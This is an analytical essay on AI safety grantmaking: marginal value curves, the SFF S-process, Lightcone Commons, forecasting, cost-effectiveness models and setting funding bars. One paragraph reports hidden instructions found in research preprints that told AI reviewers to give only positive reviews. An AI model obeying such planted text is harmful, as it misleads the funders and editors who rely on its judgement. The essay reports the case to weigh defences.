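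A funder in this position effectively has two budgets, and only the scarcer one can go to lobbying groups. It should compare a lobbying group with the other uses of that scarcer budget. The center's director saw his rejection as a choice to fund more researchers instead, but the money that paid for researchers may not have been available for lobbying. A rejected lobbying group could therefore be better per dollar than the weakest research grant the same funder approves.

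Funders also worry that a clumsy group will make AI safety a partisan issue, help lock in a bad law or use up officials' limited attention. The center's director estimated that a typical congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. The former staff member accepts that these risks justify a higher bar, but thinks funders have set it too high. AI will become a political issue anyway, and one good event may make officials more willing to attend the next.

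Advocacy groups may also struggle with how funders judge unrestricted grants. In its AI governance *Request for proposals*, Open Philanthropy sets a higher standard for general support than for specific projects and expects an organisation's plans to resemble its past successes. That is reasonable for a research group with a stable agenda. But Teles and Schmitt think the best advocates change course when politics changes, so they need flexible money and can't promise to repeat what worked before.

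The former staff member cites a best guess, from someone who knows the field, that 2.5 percent of AI safety funding goes to direct advocacy. That would have been about $20 million a year, though the figure is very uncertain because funders do not report all such grants. If tax rules keep the share low, donors who would get no deduction anyway may find unusually good opportunities among groups that foundations have passed over. They would first have to find out whether a foundation said no because of the tax rules or because of something it had heard about the group.

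## Estimating marginal value before the money is spent

Lotteries and retrospective reviews take years to show what a grant achieved, but funders have to decide now, so some try to estimate what the next dollar will do before they spend it. Evaluators can plot how the value of each extra dollar falls as an organisation receives more money, forecast what a grant will lead to, or build a cost-effectiveness model that multiplies estimates for each step between the money and the good it does. All of these methods rest on someone's judgement, but they differ in how easily that judgement can be proved wrong later.

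### Marginal value curves

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks its evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, to estimate marginal value directly. Its method is the S-process, short for "Simulation Process". In 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve recommenders took part and Jaan Tallinn supplied the money. A round works like this:

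1. Applicants ask for a speculation grant, a quick early payment. Those who get one enter the full round, and recommenders can add others.
2. Each recommender draws a curve for each organisation they evaluate. They set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the value falls in between.
3. Software simulates how each recommender would spend a given budget, always sending the next dollar wherever that recommender's curve is highest.
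4. The recommenders vote on what to discuss, meet, and revise their curves.
5. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much he values letting each of them direct more money.
6. In the simulation, the recommenders take turns giving to the best opportunity that remains on their own curves. Tallinn can then adjust the final amounts.

An organisation can therefore win a large grant because one recommender values it highly, even if most of the others would not fund it.

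Suppose a recommender has two applicants. Organisation A's first dollars do good at a rate of 10 units per million dollars, and A runs out of uses for money at $1 million. Organisation B starts at 6 units per million and can use $2 million. If A receives x million dollars and B receives y million,

A's marginal value = 10 − 10x

B's marginal value = 6 − 3y

A gets the first $400,000 because, until then, its marginal value is above 6, which is B's marginal value before B receives any money. After that, the software divides the money so that the two marginal values stay equal, and that shared value is the funding bar. With a budget of $1 million, y = 1 − x, so 10 − 10x = 6 − 3(1 − x) and x is about 0.54.

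| Budget | To A | To B | Funding bar | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.54 million | $0.46 million | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| $2 million | $0.77 million | $1.23 million | 2.3 | 4.9 |

Doubling the budget halves the bar but lowers the average by less than a quarter. The funder doesn't need a separate study to find the bar, because it learns this while dividing the money.

An error in the curves can make the bar worthless as an estimate of marginal value even if the error barely affects the choice of grants. Suppose the recommender is right about the value of B's first dollar but overestimates how much B can use, which is really $1 million. With a budget of $2 million, B still gets $1.23 million and wastes the last $0.23 million. The portfolio achieves 7.7 units, close to the 8 that the best possible split would achieve. But the recommender reports a bar of 2.3, even though the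 two organisations can use only $2 million between them and a well-advised funder would get nothing for its next dollar.

Evaluators also know least about how fast a curve falls. An organisation's record shows what it did with the money it had, but not what it would do with twice as much, and applicants have a reason to say they could use more. The estimated curves also need shrinkage, because the organisations that get the most money include some that somebody overrated.

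### How much the recommenders differ

SFF expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million in 2025 but recommended $34.33 million. It divided the recommenders into a main track of six people and two tracks of three people each, called Freedom and Fairness. It also created a simulated recommender that followed the average of everyone's curves.

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average of all curves |
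|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |
| Palisade Research | $477,000 | $441,000 | $0 | $216,000 |

The main and Freedom tracks directed similar totals, $15.0 million and $14.0 million, so if they had valued MIRI alike, they would probably have split its funding more evenly. The amounts somewhat overstate the disagreement, because once one track has funded an organisation, the others have less reason to add money. Most of MIRI's grant was a matching pledge, which pays out only if other donors give, and SFF's algorithm gave applicants a boost for accepting one.

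FAR AI got most of its money from the simulated recommender, presumably because many people rated it fairly highly but few put it at the top. MIRI got nothing from the simulated recommender. A funder's estimate of what the next dollar to either organisation would achieve therefore depends on whether the funder follows enthusiasts or the average, and the curves don't show which to follow.

The recommenders also have little time for each curve. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has been a recommender four times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that SFF's 2026 round still had more than 200 applications after the first filter, and that recommenders are supposed to spend 30 hours on a round. That leaves at most nine minutes per application, with no time for meetings. He consistently spends more than 30 hours and still felt "starved for time". He would also have been happy to see his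 choices receive vastly more money than the round had. If he is right, the marginal grant in 2026 was still very good, but he was judging projects he had picked himself.

Another 2026 recommender complains in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the process is slow and unpleasant for everyone involved, and guesses that SFF's grants achieve "probably over half" of what a better system would with the same budget. Nobody can check that guess, because no one has run a better system on the same applications.

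The speculation grants allow a limited check on whether the full process is worth running. In 2025, SFF's speculation grantors had promised or paid about $7.7 million to organisations that later received a recommendation. For seven of these organisations, the speculation grant was larger than the final recommendation, by a total of $0.59 million. The final recommendations therefore covered more than 90 percent of the speculation money. But this figure leaves out any speculation grants to organisations that the recommenders then rejected, and the recommenders may have known about the grants when they drew their curves.

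### What Lightcone Commons changed

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes how the platform opened a version of this process to any number of funders. Each evaluator submits a funding order, which specifies the project that should get the first dollars, how much it should get before the next project becomes equally good, and so on. Funders can submit their own order or rank the evaluators they want to follow.

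When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose a funder with $3 million would give a project up to $100,000, and a funder with $1 million would give it up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller one $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000.

Oliver Habryka also dropped several of SFF's rules. Applicants don't need a speculation grant to compete on equal terms, matching pledges get no special treatment, and evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise. He expects a new evaluator to spend at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and 20 to 30 hours in each quarterly round. Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money funders direct through them, and the platform takes another 3 percent.

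Evaluators don't know how much money their list will allocate, because funders can join, leave or change their budgets until the end of the round. Habryka therefore wants each funding order to continue well past the point where the money is likely to run out. This lets a donor who wants to estimate marginal value add a hypothetical $1 million to the simulation, see which projects would receive it, and read what the evaluators wrote about them. Few other funders can show which grants they would make next.

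Habryka expected participating funders to give away $15 million to $25 million in the first round. The funders included Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money also supports SFF and Coefficient Giving. Lightcone Commons has since decided the first round's grants. The list of recipients can show where the money went based on the evaluators' curves, but it is far too early to know whether the curves were right.

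The splitting rule gives funders a reason to hide their interest. If two funders with equal budgets both want to give a project $100,000, each pays $50,000. If one of them leaves the project off its list, the other pays the full $100,000. Mowshowitz thinks nobody could do this much without being obvious. That seems plausible in a small group whose members can read one another's funding orders, but it may stop being true if hundreds of newly rich donors join. The fee gives evaluators a reason to be persuasive, because one who attracts $2 million earns $40,000 whether or not the grants work.

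### Forecasts and calibration

An estimate of marginal value, such as "4.6 units per million", is hard to prove wrong because no one ever observes the value itself. A forecast such as "the grantee will publish its results by June" is much easier to check. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, the funder began experimenting with recording probabilities for such forecasts in early 2016.

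A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so that about 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent chance come true. A useful forecaster also tells likely events from unlikely ones, which statisticians call resolution. If half of all milestones succeed, someone who gives every milestone a 50 percent chance is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which milestones are more likely to succeed.

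The Brier score rewards both:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Saying 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

By March 2022, Open Philanthropy had recorded 2,850 predictions about its grants. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring and staff had scored 743. The overall Brier score was 0.217, which breaks down as

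0.217 = 0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (resolution) + 0.250 (uncertainty)

The uncertainty term is the score a forecaster would get by always predicting the average success rate, which was about 50 percent here. The miscalibration was tiny, although staff were overconfident when they gave an event a chance of 90 percent or more. The resolution was modest, about what a forecaster would get by sorting events into two equal piles, with 69 percent happening in one and 31 percent in the other.

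These figures may make the staff's predictions look better than they were, since the person who made a prediction usually scored it too. Staff had also left many predictions unscored until the grant came up for renewal, so the scored ones may not be typical. The charity evaluator GiveWell similarly reviewed its own forecasts about grants, covering the 198 that had resolved out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. It found that its score was reasonable but its forecasting practice needed a lot of work.

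Most grant forecasts are about milestones, such as a hire, a publication or a budget. One recorded forecast gave a 75 percent chance that the funder would renew its own grant after a year, which tests whether staff can predict their colleagues' decisions. Good calibration shows that staff understand their grantees, but a grantmaker could be perfectly calibrated about whether research groups will publish on time while funding research that makes no difference to AI safety.

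Forecasts of the results that do matter usually take too long to resolve. Coefficient Giving reports that only 13 percent of Open Philanthropy's predictions were about events four or more years ahead. It found no clear relationship between accuracy and time horizon, but its staff had chosen which long-range questions to ask. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found that they were often too vague to judge.

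The Brier score is also a poor test of forecasts about long shots. Suppose a grantmaker gives each project a 5 percent chance of a great success, but the real chance is 1 percent. The grantmaker overstates the expected value fivefold, yet the average Brier score gets worse by only 0.0016. Counting successes works better, because if the 5 percent figure were right, 100 such projects would produce one success or none only about 4 percent of the time. A funder that saw so few would have good reason to doubt its staff's estimates.

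### Forecasts with and without the grant

A grantmaker needs two forecasts to estimate a grant's marginal value, because a single forecast leaves out the counterfactual. For example, the grantmaker might forecast a 60 percent chance that an applicant will still work on alignment in two years with the grant and a 45 percent chance without it. The grant's estimated effect is the difference of 15 percentage points.

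A funder can test only one of its two forecasts for each applicant. It can still check the forecasts as a group by comparing its "with" forecasts to what happened to grantees, and its "without" forecasts to what happened to rejected applicants. If 60 percent of both groups stay in the field, the staff are good at predicting success but bad at predicting what their money adds. This check is most trustworthy when the funder chooses among borderline applicants by lottery.

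Staff may also distort their forecasts to get a grant approved. A grantmaker who thinks an outcome is 70 percent likely could report 90 percent to persuade a senior colleague, which would produce the same overconfidence that Open Philanthropy found in high-probability forecasts. Someone other than the grant's champion could make a second set of forecasts and score both.

### AI models as forecasters and reviewers

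AI models could make it practical to collect forecasts for every applicant, including the ones a funder rejects in five minutes. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues tested whether a model could predict which of two AI research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on earlier pairs of ideas and let it look up related papers. It picked the better idea in 77 percent of 1,585 test pairs. On a smaller set of pairs about language processing, it was right 64 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for human experts.

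This evidence is unusually relevant to alignment grants because the forecasters judged ideas from the same broad field before seeing the results. But a benchmark score can show that a method worked without showing that anyone needed it. The training also mattered, since OpenAI's o3, a leading general model at the time, did no better than chance even when it could look up the same papers. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a model without that training may now do much better.

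General forecasting has improved quickly too. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute put the best AI model's Brier score on its ForecastBench test at 0.101 (lower is better), compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. A year later, a commenter on Chen's list of open questions about grantmaking wrote that AIs were "now superhuman at forecasting". Even if that is true of elections and company valuations, a grant often depends on private facts about a few people, which a model won't have unless someone provides them.

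SFF already uses an AI tool to suggest improvements to recommenders' notes, according to one of its organisers, who was replying to Habryka's post. The tool uses a checklist of seven features that the most useful past notes had. It may make the reasoning clearer, but it doesn't test whether the recommendation is right. Habryka plans to give evaluators a large AI budget and let them work out their own methods.

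A funder could test an AI evaluator on its old applications, but a recent model's training data may include the projects' results. The funder should therefore use projects whose results never became public, or a model whose training data ended before the results came out. It should also compare the model with its own staff on the same cases, and look separately at applications near the funding bar, because a model that can only spot hopeless applications would save time but wouldn't help choose the marginal grant.

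Applicants can also tailor their proposals to an AI reviewer. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 research preprints, some of which told AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. Funders can easily remove hidden text, but if every applicant can ask the same model how to improve a proposal, a high score may show only that the applicant did so. Running the same model a thousand times also won't average out errors that all the runs share.

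### Models of field-building

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, built cost-effectiveness models of programmes that bring students and professionals into safety research. It measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), which are years of research weighted by the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance, with later work counting for less.

| Programme | Approximate cost | QARYs per $1 million |
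|---|---|---|
| Evening social at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference | $5,200 | 28,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans, which are hidden flaws planted in AI models | $65,000 | 390 |
| Salary and costs of a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 170 |
| Atlas Fellowship for secondary-school students | $9 million | 5 |

The best programme in the table is more than 5,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. In the model, the social produces about 150 QARYs, equivalent to less than two years of a talented scientist's work on trojans at 84 QARYs a year. That makes the estimate less implausible than it sounds for one evening. Even if the social's real effect were a hundredth of the estimate, it would still be more cost-effective than paying the scientist.

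The figure of 28,000 is the average return on the $5,200 spent on the social. The marginal return on a larger budget could be close to zero, so the social isn't necessarily a good use of the next $1 million. The organisers can't hold 190 socials at one conference, and a second one would mostly attract the same people. To use such a model for a marginal grant, a funder has to run it for the programme at its present size and at the larger size, then divide the extra benefit by the extra cost.

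These results depend heavily on judgements about ability and topic. In the model, a year of a scientist's work is worth about 50 times as much as a year of a doctoral student's work on the same topic. A hypothetical prize on power aversion, or how to keep AI systems from seeking power, came out about 25 times as cost-effective as the trojan prize, mainly because the modellers considered the topic more relevant. A reader who disagreed about the topic could reverse the ranking without disputing the facts about either prize. The center intended the models only to inform its decisions.

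Arb Research's study of AI Safety Camp counted new researchers but didn't rate their ability. The center did rate ability, so its figures come closer to measuring what a funder cares about, but they depend more on opinion.

### How much a chance is worth

Models can be more useful when a funder runs them backwards to find how much a grant would have to achieve. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an example from outside AI. The Jones Act requires ships carrying goods between American ports to be American-flagged and American-built. Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving calculated that his organisation would pay $1.7 million for a 1 percent chance of repealing the Act ten years early. Coefficient's global health and wellbeing teams now ask for 1,000 units of good per dollar, half their earlier bar, so the calculation implies that early repeal is worth $170 billion, or $17 billion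 a year.

Balsa Research, a small group working to reform the Act, wants to raise $650,000 for the next year. By Matthews's figures, that is worth paying if it raises the chance of early repeal by about 0.4 percentage points. A funder can ask Balsa, its critics and people in Congress whether 0.4 points is plausible, which is a much clearer question than whether Balsa is a good organisation.

Economists can study the $17 billion. When the government suspended the Act for petroleum products in March 2026, Balsa could watch foreign tankers enter the trade while the American fleet stayed fully employed. There is no such evidence for the 0.4 points. For an AI law, both numbers are guesses, because no one has observed the law's benefits either.

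### Dollars per unit of existential risk

Some funders want to compare all their grants by how much they reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. A convenient unit is a reduction of one in a million.

In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, very roughly estimated that Open Philanthropy's last dollars would prevent a catastrophe at a cost of $200 trillion, or $200 million per one-in-a-million reduction in risk. The same year, the researcher Linch Zhang proposed a fund for projects that would cut existential risk by 0.01 percentage points for $100 million to $1 billion, or $1 million to $10 million per one-in-a-million reduction. Cotra's figure, which used pandemic preparation as an example, is 20 to 200 times as high. Part of the gap arises because she was estimating what a very large budget could still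 buy after funding everything better, while Zhang was describing what a new fund should aim for.

If AI safety funders give $1.8 billion in 2026, existential risk would fall by 0.0009 percentage points using Cotra's estimate of the cost of reducing it, and by 0.18 percentage points using Zhang's lowest estimate. Current evidence can't rule out either estimate.

It is easy to see how such wide gaps arise. Suppose two people estimate the effect of a $10 million grant for a new alignment technique:

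| Input | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe without the technique | 5% | 20% |
| Share of such catastrophes a technique like this could prevent | 10% | 40% |
| Chance that the research succeeds | 2% | 8% |
| Chance that leading companies adopt it | 25% | 75% |
| Chance that nobody else would have found it in time | 5% | 30% |
| **Cost per one-in-a-million reduction** | **$8 million** | **$7,000** |

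Each of these inputs differs by at most a factor of six, but the results differ by a factor of about 1,150. Someone who is optimistic on one question may well be optimistic on the others, so the errors often compound instead of cancelling.

The pessimist and the optimist disagree less when they compare two alignment techniques that would prevent the same catastrophes, because the first two inputs are the same for both grants and cancel out. That leaves a factor of 72. The three remaining inputs are also the ones people can learn about within a few years, by checking whether the research worked, whether companies used it and whether another group found it first. A funder can rank its alignment grants without settling how likely a catastrophe is, but it needs the first two inputs to compare alignment with biosecurity or to decide whether to keep the money for later.

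### Which estimates can be proved wrong

| Method | Cost | How people can game it | What later facts can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal value curves | 20 to 50 hours per evaluator per round | Applicants exaggerate how much they can use, and funders hide their interest | Whether the grantee found a use for the last part of the money |
| Recorded forecasts | Minutes per question, plus the time to score it | Staff choose easy questions or score themselves kindly | Whether the event happened |
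| Cost-effectiveness models | Days or weeks per programme | Modellers adjust inputs that few readers will check | Some of the inputs, but rarely the final figure |

The cost estimates for forecasts and models are rough guesses, but even the expensive methods cost little compared with the grants. Twelve recommenders who each spend 30 hours on a round at $100 an hour cost $36,000, about 0.1 percent of what SFF recommended in 2025. Lightcone Commons's 5 percent fee would be $1 million on a $20 million round, though that also pays for checking grantees and sending the money.

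Forecasts are the easiest of the three methods to prove wrong, but they are the least direct measure of what a funder wants to know, which is the value of a marginal grant. Cost-effectiveness models estimate that value directly, but hardly any fact could refute one. Curves are the only method that routinely produces a funding bar, so they are most useful to a funder that gives to many organisations. Such a funder can make the curves easier to check by attaching forecasts to the end of each one, where the last of the money would be spent.

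Suppose a research group asks for $3 million, and the evaluator's curve reaches the bar at $2.5 million. Before approving that amount, the evaluator asks what the last $500,000 would pay for, and the group says two more researchers and their computing. The evaluator predicts a 70 percent chance that the group will hire both within a year if it gets the full $2.5 million, and 30 percent if it gets only $2 million. If the group still has the $500,000 in the bank a year later, the curve was probably too flat. If similar groups that got less money hired just as many people, the evaluator was wrong about what the money added. After 30 or 40 such grants, the funder would know whether its evaluators tend to overestimate how much organisations can use, and could lower the ends of their curves accordingly.

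## Setting the funding bar

A funder can use marginal value curves to find its bar once it has chosen a budget, but the curves do not determine how large the budget should be. A funder with savings also has to compare this year's proposals with those it could support later, and with what other funders could do with the money. Its bar should equal the value of the best of these alternatives. A grant below the bar may still do some good, but the money would do more elsewhere.

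### Equal value at the margin

A funder that uses marginal value curves divides its budget so that the last dollar to each organisation does equal good. If the last dollar did more good at one organisation than at another, the funder could do more good by moving money to the first. Similarly, two funders with the same goal can do more good by moving money between them if one's last dollar does more good than the other's.

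The rule also applies to different years, with two adjustments. Saved money earns a return, and it may arrive too late to matter. If the return is r and the chance that money will still be useful next year is p, the best plan meets this condition:

marginal value this year = p × (1 + r) × marginal value next year

Suppose a funder has $10 million to spend over two years. Each year, the marginal value of spending starts at 10 units per million dollars and falls by 1 unit with every million spent. Savings earn 10 percent, and p is 0.8, so a dollar saved is worth 0.88 times next year's marginal value. The table shows the best plan and how it changes if another donor might contribute $5 million next year.

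| New money next year | Spend now | Bar this year | Bar next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.5 million | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| $5 million for certain | $7.8 million | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| $5 million with a 50% chance | $6.6 million | 3.4 | 1.3 if it arrives, 6.3 if not |

If the funder expects the new donor, this year's bar falls by half, even though the proposals are as good as before. Lowering the bar can therefore be the right response to future wealth, but the funder's marginal grants still do less good than they used to.

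Funders can't always put money to its best use, so the value of a marginal grant can differ between them. In an appeal to new donors, Coefficient Giving wrote that it could typically offer them AI safety grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal grants of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient had a reason to make its offer sound attractive, but it also explained that Good Ventures is poorly placed to support some areas and organisations. A new donor without those limits should probably start with these rather than add to what Good Ventures already funds.

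### Open Philanthropy's last dollar

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, framed the choice between giving now and later as a question about its "last dollar", the money it would spend at the end. In 2015 it required any grant to look clearly better than cash transfers to extremely poor people, because it could always give away billions through such transfers.

By 2016, Open Philanthropy had tentatively decided that its last dollar would do more good than a dollar given to GiveWell's top charities, most of which GiveWell rated at 3 to 7 times as good as cash. It imagined four ways it might find billions of dollars' worth of much better grants, including an outstanding cause such as AI risk. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of making the last dollar five times as good as the top charities, there was a 34 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁴) that at least one would. The last dollar would then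 be worth, on average, 1.7 times as much as a dollar given to the charities, even if it were worthless in every other case.

This argument is sensitive to a probability that nobody could check. If each possibility has a 5 percent chance, the same calculation gives 0.93, which favors the charities. Open Philanthropy called its view unstable and said it was of little use for deciding on particular grants. It kept a simpler limit of 5 percent of its capital per year. It also decided not to change its budgets every time its view changed, because swings of more than $100 million a year would make it very hard for grantees to plan.

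### When to spend on AI risk

Later models work out a full schedule of spending instead of valuing only the last dollar. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models one funder with $4 billion that wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people, to go well. Each year the funder spends some money on safety research and some on influence over AI development, and invests the rest. Returns diminish steeply, so doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times the progress. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as research and influence accumulate. A computer searches for the spending schedule that gives the best chance of success across all possible AGI arrival dates.

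The table gives the best share of capital to spend each year until 2030. It shows a range where the published figures differ.

| How hard safety is | AGI expected by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Funders were then spending at most 3 percent a year. But the best spending schedule was generally only 5 to 15 percent better than spending just the investment returns, so in this model a moderately wrong rate loses fairly little value.

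The model also gives a marginal value, but it isn't believable. Adding 10 percent to the starting $4 billion raises the chance of success by about 1.5 percentage points, which works out to $27,000 for each one-in-a-million reduction in risk. That is nearly 40 times cheaper than the lowest figure in Linch Zhang's 2021 proposal. Tristan Cook estimated the model's roughly 40 inputs and wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes" on each, and sometimes no more.

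In a rival model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended spending rate never exceeds 5 percent a year, even when AGI is close. The author qualifies the result with "If this model is correct. Which it's not." Both models support spending faster when timelines are shorter, but their highest rates differ by a factor of seven.

### New timelines and new wealth

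Cook and Corlouer cited a public forecast that put the median date for AGI at 2040. In 2026, the head of Coefficient's AI work wrote that transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and that he had shortened his timelines because of progress in coding agents and the revenue of AI companies. If he is right, p is lower, and saved money loses value faster.

Expected new wealth is also a reason to spend now, if it will come from other people. Cook and Corlouer assumed that a funder's money grows in proportion to what it has saved, so spending today leaves less for later, but Anthropic's employees will have their shares whether or not today's funders save anything. After early experiments, the two researchers doubted that new donors would change their results much, but they ran those experiments four years before the Anthropic listing.

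If the field has $5 billion to $7 billion in capital, the $1.8 billion that AI safety funders expected to give in 2026 would be 25 to 35 percent of it. Whether the field is spending too slowly by Cook and Corlouer's standard therefore depends on how much of the new wealth counts as AI safety money, which nobody knows yet.

The philosopher William MacAskill has argued for saving some money until more capable AI systems can do much more with it. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that AI can already do many tasks, and that donors should spend while people still have some control over it. Similarly, *we need unhobbled donors* argues that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late, because a policy group needs years to earn trust.

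The two sides disagree less than they seem to. MacAskill also thinks the best option will often be to spend now on whatever will let donors give faster and more effectively at the crucial time. A funder that accepts this should judge a new organisation partly by how much money it could use well in two years.

### The price of an hour

A funder can run out of staff time before it runs out of money. Every grant uses some of both, so it has to beat what the money and the hours could achieve elsewhere:

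value of the grant > cost × bar + hours × value of an hour

Dividing by the cost gives the value per dollar that a grant needs:

required value per dollar = bar + (hours × value of an hour) / cost

Suppose the bar is 1 unit of value per dollar and an hour of a grantmaker's time is worth 2,000 units.

| Grant | Staff hours | Required value per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 40 | 2.6 |
| $50,000 | 5 | 1.2 |
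| $500,000 | 60 | 1.24 |
| $5 million | 80 | 1.03 |
| $160 million | 400 | 1.005 |

If a funder spends a full week on every $50,000 application, staff time adds so much to the cost of each grant that the funder should reject many projects worth twice the amount requested. If it can decide nearly as well in five hours, it can fund those projects. Quick reviews, standard stipends and regrantors therefore matter most for small grants. For a $160 million grant, even 400 hours of review add only half a percent to the cost, so a shortage of staff is a poor reason to hurry.

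The value of an hour of a grantmaker's time is what the funder could achieve by spending it on the best grant it would otherwise miss. 80,000 Hours quotes Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient, who expects a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. $30 million over 1,500 working hours is $20,000 an hour. At that rate, each hour is worth 2,000 units if the grants do 10 percent more good than the bar requires, and nothing if they only just meet the bar.

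### Whether good grants go unmade

Muehlhauser argues that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions usually "sit in an account for another year". The delay loses some value, but the money can still be spent later. If $30 million of missed grants would have been worth 1.5 units per dollar and the saved money is worth 1 unit per dollar, the year's loss is 15 million units, a third of what the grants would have achieved.

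There is good evidence that funders would make more grants if they had more staff, since several have told 80,000 Hours so. How good those extra grants would be is less clear, as Peter Favaloro's team had found few excellent projects ready to fund. Extra staff may help most by finding founders for projects that do not exist yet, which takes far more time than answering applications.

If an hour of staff time is worth $2,000 to a funder and costs it perhaps $200 in salary and overheads, the funder should keep hiring until the gap closes. If the gap persists, either the funder can't find people it trusts with the work or it has overestimated what they would add. The 80,000 Hours profile supports the first explanation, since it reports high hiring standards and little training for the job.

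Funders may also investigate too slowly. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve recommenders each spent the expected 30 hours in 2025, they directed about $95,000 per hour of work. Nobody has measured whether their choices were worse than those of grantmakers who take weeks. If their choices were no worse, alignment funders could relieve much of the shortage by copying their approach.

A funder can estimate the value of the extra hours it would need to examine more applications. It could pick 30 at random from those it never had time to examine and spend 40 hours on each. Suppose three deserve grants of $500,000 each, and those grants are worth 1.5 units per dollar. They add 750,000 units beyond their cost, or 625 for each of the 1,200 hours. The funder would still have a real shortage of hours, but each extra hour would be worth less than a third of the 2,000 units in the example.

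### How two thresholds moved

The Long-Term Future Fund's history shows how far a bar can move when a funder depends on yearly donations. An investigator scored each application from −5 to +5, other managers sometimes added scores, and the fund approved grants whose average score passed a threshold. In 2023 the fund estimated how much money it would need at each threshold, based on its recent applications.

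| Threshold | When it applied | Money needed for six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Before November 2022 | $7.5 million |
| 2.5 | November 2022 to July 2023 | $5 million |
| 2.9 | Later in 2023 | Between $1 million and $5 million |

The fund had unusually many good applications and unusually few donations. One common type of applicant was a recent graduate of a leading university whose research plan did not excite the managers. Most such applicants would have narrowly cleared the funding bar in October 2022 but narrowly missed it a few months later.

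The scores don't show how much the marginal value rose. Managers mainly tried to judge whether a grant would pass, and they scored clear cases less carefully, so a score of 2.9 doesn't mean a grant was 45 percent better than one scored 2.0. The fund announced its closure in August 2026, so there is no current threshold to compare with these figures.

The fund could have kept its bar steadier by saving in good years, but it chose not to. Its managers did not consider themselves experts on timing, they could not invest as boldly as a large foundation, and donors had complained about slow spending. Leaving the saving to donors is reasonable if they watch the bar and give more when it rises, but in 2023 too few did.

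Coefficient's global health and wellbeing team expresses its bar in units of value, so changes in the bar are easier to interpret. The bar was roughly 2,100 in 2023. By the end of 2025, Good Ventures' assets had grown by about 50 percent, yet the bar had fallen only to 2,000. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) attributes this partly to new areas with better opportunities. A funder can therefore spend more without lowering its standards much if it keeps finding good new work.

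Seven months later the bar dropped to 1,000. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving explains that it lowered the bar mainly because it now expects much more money in future from Good Ventures and others. This is the two-year example on a large scale.

Coefficient also used the equal-value rule to divide money between itself and GiveWell. It calculated that its new bar equaled about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, while GiveWell's bar was 6. GiveWell's marginal grant was therefore about a third better, and Coefficient raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion.

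The conversion between the two scales is rough. When staff of both organisations assessed a sample of Coefficient's grants in 2025, Coefficient's estimates were about three times GiveWell's. Many of these were policy or research grants with uncertain payoffs, as most alignment grants are. Alignment funders have no common scale, so they can't expect to notice when one funder's marginal grant is a third better than another's, though they might notice a tenfold difference that would be worth acting on.

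### Faster decisions and larger grants

Besides changing its AI safety budget, Coefficient Giving has shortened its grant investigations and removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above its bar. Most of its AI safety and biosecurity grants of more than $20 million date from 2026. One of the new grants gives the research group Epoch AI $68 million over three years, more than twice what Coefficient gave it in the previous four.

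Coefficient approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute in 12 days. Suppose such a grant is worth 1.3 units per dollar if the plan is sound, and there is a 5 percent chance that it has a fatal flaw which another 80 hours of work would reveal. Finding the flaw would save $10 million, so the extra work is worth 500,000 units on average and takes staff time worth 160,000. But if the delay gives the founder a 10 percent chance of leaving for another job, it also loses 285,000 units on average. The net gain from the extra work is then 55,000 units, which is almost nothing on a grant of this size. If the chance of losing the founder is 20 percent, the funder should approve the grant at once.

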